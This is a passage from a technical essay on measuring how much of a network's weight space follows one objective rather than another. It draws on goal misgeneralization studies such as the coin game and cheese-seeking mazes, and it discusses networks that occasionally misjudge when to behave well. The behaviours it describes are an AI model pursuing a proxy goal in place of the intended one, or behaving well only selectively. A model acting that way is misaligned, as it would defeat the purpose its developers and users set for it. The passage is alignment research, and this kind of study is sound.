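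If every remaining network of both kinds gets the example right, both shares are 1 and R stays the same. R can still change early on, because many networks that follow A or B on the test inputs do badly on the training task, and examples may remove more of one kind than the other. Once all the remaining networks get ordinary examples right, only examples that separate A from B change R.

Suppose A's networks are always right and each of B's is wrong on 0.1% of examples. After 10,000 examples, on average 0.999^10,000 of B's volume is left, or about 1/22,000, so the odds have shifted in favour of A by a factor of about 22,000.

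| Share of examples on which B's networks err | Shift in the odds after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.01% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 22,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 4 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

These figures compare average volumes. The gradual shift applies when B's networks make different mistakes from one another, for instance because each occasionally misjudges when to behave well. If B is instead a definite objective that differs from A on exactly 0.1% of inputs, the first such input rules out all of B's networks, and only about 1 in 22,000 sets of 10,000 examples contains no such input.

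Training usually tolerates a small shortfall in performance, which can let B survive. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act in many layouts of an environment, called levels. A proxy goal leads to the intended behaviour in most training levels but not in some other levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average reward. The paper proves that if at most 1% of training levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal. The theorem does not give the share of weight space that such policies occupy.

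### Choices that the ratio depends on

For a network trained from random weights, the natural prior measure is the distribution of those starting weights, but the relative volumes depend on its width. Suppose that following A requires 100 weights close to 1, following B requires the same 100 weights to be close to 2, and the two regions are otherwise alike. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1, A has about 10⁶⁵ times the volume of B. With a standard deviation of 2, the factor is about 10¹⁶. For a network that starts from pretrained weights, there is no agreed measure.

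The test inputs determine what counts as following an objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify a level as distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal, even if other such policies do well. For example, a mouse that heads for the corner of a maze may have several equally short routes, only one of which passes the cheese it is meant to find. Measuring R requires stricter test inputs, on which no behaviour counts as following both objectives.

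Test inputs that separate A from B may fail to separate B from a third objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that, like the one in Hubinger's example, went to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions in front of the wall. A system can therefore appear to have one objective based on its actions and another based on its internal estimates.

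A third choice is how closely a network has to match an objective to count as following it. With 100 yes-or-no test inputs, only one pattern of answers agrees with A on all of them, but about 79 million patterns agree on at least 95. A strict cutoff leaves out networks that follow A with a few mistakes, while a loose one includes networks that follow something else. Reporting the volume at every level of agreement is safer than picking one cutoff.

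Some networks follow neither objective. If A has a volume of 10⁻⁶⁰, B has 10⁻⁶² and the other solutions have 10⁻⁵⁰, then R is 100, but a random solution almost never follows A or B. Langosco and colleagues propose recognizing such cases by comparing how probable a sequence of actions is for an agent pursuing some goal and for an arbitrary policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of a goal both to an agent that reached the right place and to one that competently went to the wrong place, but 7% to an agent that got stuck. The method needs a prior over possible goals, which they say is generally hard to define, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

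### Guess and check, and the density of states

The most direct method is guess and check, which draws random networks, keeps those that fit the training set, and counts how many follow each objective. This gives an unbiased estimate of each share but is practical only for tiny training sets. If a random network has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 30 yes-or-no examples right, and 1% of the solutions follow B, finding 100 of them takes about 10¹³ draws.

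A joint density of states avoids the long wait. The algorithm that Pakman and colleagues used could record agreement with objective A instead of test accuracy. If the outputs are yes or no and A and B disagree on every test input, a network that never agrees with A always agrees with B, so one curve contains both volumes. The algorithm doesn't determine the curve's overall scale, but R doesn't depend on it.

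The curve would have to be much wider than those measured so far. Pakman and colleagues covered about ten percentage points around the most common test accuracy. They divided this range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and joined the pieces where they overlapped. In one case, they used four windows of about four points each to cover the range from 62% to 72%. At the same spacing, going from no agreement with A to full agreement would take 49 windows. If each of the 48 joins added an independent error of about 10%, R would typically be off by a factor of two. A walk that gets trapped in part of its window would be a more serious problem, because the resulting curve can look smooth and still be wrong.

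### Local volumes and the precision problem

A researcher could also train one network to follow A and another to follow B, then compare their local volumes. This comparison doesn't count the separate regions for each objective, so the objective with the smaller measured region could still have far more total volume.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) gives a theoretical bound that illustrates how many more regions one kind of solution could have than another. The proof compares all solutions with "compositional" ones, in which a separate neuron in the first hidden layer computes each basic operation of the task. Other solutions can place copies of these operations in later layers. For P operations and L layers of W neurons, the proof uses W^(P(L−1)) as the number of ways to place the copies. With three operations and four layers of 100 neurons, this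 is 10¹⁸. The bound assumes each arrangement has at least the same volume per operation, so it cannot replace measuring the regions.

Even if each objective had only one region, estimating the two volumes separately would not work for a large network. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume for Pythia 31M at 10^(−3.6×10⁸), so an error of 0.1% in the exponent changes the volume by 360,000 orders of magnitude. Rounding the exponent to two digits leaves the volume uncertain by about five million orders of magnitude in either direction. To tell which of two such networks has ten times the volume of the other, we would need exponents accurate to about nine digits.

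The ratio R may be far less extreme than either volume. Two language models with different objectives need much of the same knowledge of grammar and facts, and requiring this knowledge might reduce both volumes by nearly the same factor, which would cancel in R. But the errors in separate local-volume estimates may not cancel, so the method has to measure the ratio directly.

### Free-energy differences along a path

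Physicists often face the same problem when estimating free energies. A standard remedy is to change one system gradually into another and add up the small differences in free energy at each step. Here, one would start with all the networks that fit the training data and gradually require them to agree with A.

Let E be the number of test inputs on which a network departs from A. Sample the solutions with probability proportional to their prior measure times e^(−βE). At β = 0 this is the Gibbs learner, and as β grows only networks that follow A everywhere remain. The logarithm of the total weight falls at a rate equal to the average of E, so

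ln(V_A/V) = −∫ ⟨E⟩ dβ, from β = 0 to infinity

where V is the volume of all solutions, V_A is the part that follows A, and the angle brackets denote the average at a given β. Doing the same for B and subtracting gives ln R. The enormous exponent in V cancels, and neither calculation has to estimate it.

The five-weight perceptron provides a check. After four examples it has six solutions, the teacher and five others. Let E be 0 for the teacher and 1 for each of the others. The average of E is 5/6 at β = 0, 0.65 at β = 1 and 0.20 at β = 3, and it approaches zero as β grows. The area under the curve of average E against β is ln 6, or 1.79, so the teacher's share is e^(−1.79), or one sixth, which matches the direct count.

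The method requires a sampler that reaches equilibrium at every β. Samplers that start from random weights can fail to reach specialized solutions. If a similar barrier separates the solutions that follow A from the rest, the integral will be wrong. One check is to run the calculation backwards from a network that already follows A. If the two directions give different answers, the sampler has not reached equilibrium. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has, since both runs could miss the same region.

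### What researchers have measured so far

No published experiment appears to have measured how much of a network's weight space leads to each of several objectives. The closest result, from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, concerns kinds of solution in a tiny network trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct them. The network's weights assign each number an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon solution represents all six numbers and has a lower loss than the pentagon solution, which represents only five, but it also has a higher learning coefficient.

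The researchers drew networks from the Bayesian distribution, using ten data sets of each size, and sorted the draws by their number of corners. Hexagons overtook pentagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the free-energy formula's prediction of about 600. So researchers can measure such shares when the network is small and a simple rule can classify every draw. Although the measured shares described the Bayesian learner well, they did not predict this step in training, where gradient descent never went from a pentagon to a hexagon. The paper suggests that the two regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them.

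**Image cues.** Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) come closer to comparing objectives in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They built training sets in which several features of an image predicted the label equally well. In one, the colour, shape, size and orientation of a simple figure always varied together. They then tested the trained networks on images that mixed the features. A network can't follow two features on all of these images, so the solutions for each feature occupy separate parts of the version space, as R requires.

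Three types of network, each trained ten times from different random weights, relied overwhelmingly on colour. Two types followed colour almost perfectly, while the third also used some of the other features. When the researchers left colour out, networks relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces labelled by ethnicity, gender and age, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three labels fully explained how the networks classified the training images, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. Such networks would count as following neither A nor B.

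Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions using the preferred features are far more abundant in weight space, but they measured abundance indirectly. First, they trained networks to use a particular feature, moved the weights some distance, and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after a large move, while networks that had used other features tended to switch to colour. This test shows where training leads, which is what volume is supposed to explain. Second, they joined solutions for two features by a curve of near-zero loss and checked which feature the networks along it used. On the curve from colour to orientation, nearly all the networks used colour.

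Neither distance translates reliably into volume. In a network with 100,000 weights, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³² times the volume. A single curve also passes through a negligible part of the space. Simplicity gives some independent support. The smallest networks that could learn each feature had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were too few for orientation. This order matches the order of preference, although shape came before size in the order of the distances.

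In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned the wrong goal from different random starting weights, although the reward was correct. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fits the arithmetic of the ratio, because if ignoring the coin always failed on those levels, 1,000 training levels would shift the odds by about 600 million to 1. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins wherever they were.

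The maze task required more varied training. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there in new mazes. It still relied partly on location when the training mazes placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, and stopped only once the region was quite large. The mouse could have learned to go to the region first and then look for the cheese, a goal that fits all of those training mazes. Adding varied examples changes the ratio between two goals only if the goals lead to different behavior on those examples.

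In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. That figure describes the choices of a trained agent, but a comparison with a share of weight space would require the percentage of separately trained agents that prefer colour.

### The geometry of the regret landscape

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. It replaces the training loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward a policy earns. The free-energy formula keeps its form, with n as the number of episodes. The estimate of regret can use episodes from earlier versions of the policy, because it reweights each one by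 how likely the new policy would be to take the same actions.

A simple policy therefore remains more probable than a complex one with lower regret until n/log n reaches the difference in their learning coefficients λ divided by the difference in their regrets.

The experiment used a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main series, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. During training, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then went to the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimates of λ in these three stages were 28, 126 and 329. The formula would give a switch to the cheese at about 250,000 episodes if the corner policy's regret were higher by 0.01, and at about 20,000 if it were higher by 0.1.

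If the cheese is always in the corner, no episode distinguishes going to the cheese from going to the corner, and the mouse learns to go to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in most episodes, training could also skip the stage in which the mouse goes to the corner. This happened in every run at two of the twelve settings, both of which gave later rewards nearly the same value as immediate ones.

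The calculation compares two local regions and leaves out the constants that depend on their size and number, so it does not give the total volume for each objective. The estimates of λ also fell gradually during the last stage of every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The same objective can therefore have different values of λ, depending on how the weights represent it. Elliott and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how the Bayesian distribution over policies relates to where gradient training ends.

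### A direct test

The decisive check would be to predict each objective's share from volume and then count how often training produces that objective. Researchers have already done this kind of counting with language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, all starting from the same pretrained weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On cases such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

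Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that such models form two clusters. Averaging the weights of two models from the same cluster gives another good model, but the loss rises along the straight line between models from different clusters. Models in one cluster are sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the other rely more on which words the sentences share. A model's cluster predicted its strategy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. In a related task, models near the centre of a cluster stayed there as training continued. How often training reaches each strategy may therefore depend on which cluster it enters early on, and nobody has measured the clusters' volumes.

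A test that includes the volumes should start with something much smaller. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fit two rules. One requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies the second rule but not the first, so strings like this show which rule a network has learned.

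With strings of eight brackets, the whole problem is small enough for a density of states. There are 256 strings. The rules agree on 200 of them, 14 that nest properly and 186 with unequal numbers, and disagree on the other 56. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Train on the 200 strings, and use the 56 others only to identify the rule.
2. Estimate the volume of solutions at each level of agreement with the nesting rule, before looking at any trained networks.
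3. Train 1,000 networks from weights drawn from the same prior measure, and keep those that classify all 200 strings correctly.
4. Compare the two distributions of agreement on the 56 strings.

Each step of the random walk would evaluate 256 short strings, where Pakman and colleagues needed more than 10,000 images.

The comparison should cover the full distributions, because an average agreement of 50% could mean that half the networks follow each rule or that all of them give mixed answers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found such a split among networks trained to add numbers, with some runs succeeding and others failing. It therefore reports the probability of success separately from how well the successful runs do.

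A thousand runs are enough to test predictions of moderate shares. If volume predicts that 10% of networks follow the nesting rule, about 100 of the thousand should, give or take 10. If it predicts one in a million, finding five such networks would refute the prediction, but finding none would only show that the frequency is probably below 0.3%. So the researchers should look for architectures in which both rules have a substantial share.

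One match would not be enough, because training and volume could both favour the simpler rule for different reasons. A stronger test would vary the depth, width or starting weights and check whether the frequencies follow the predicted shares. It would also vary the optimizer, batch size and learning rate, which do not affect the volumes. If changing these settings changes how often each rule appears, volume alone does not determine which objective training finds.
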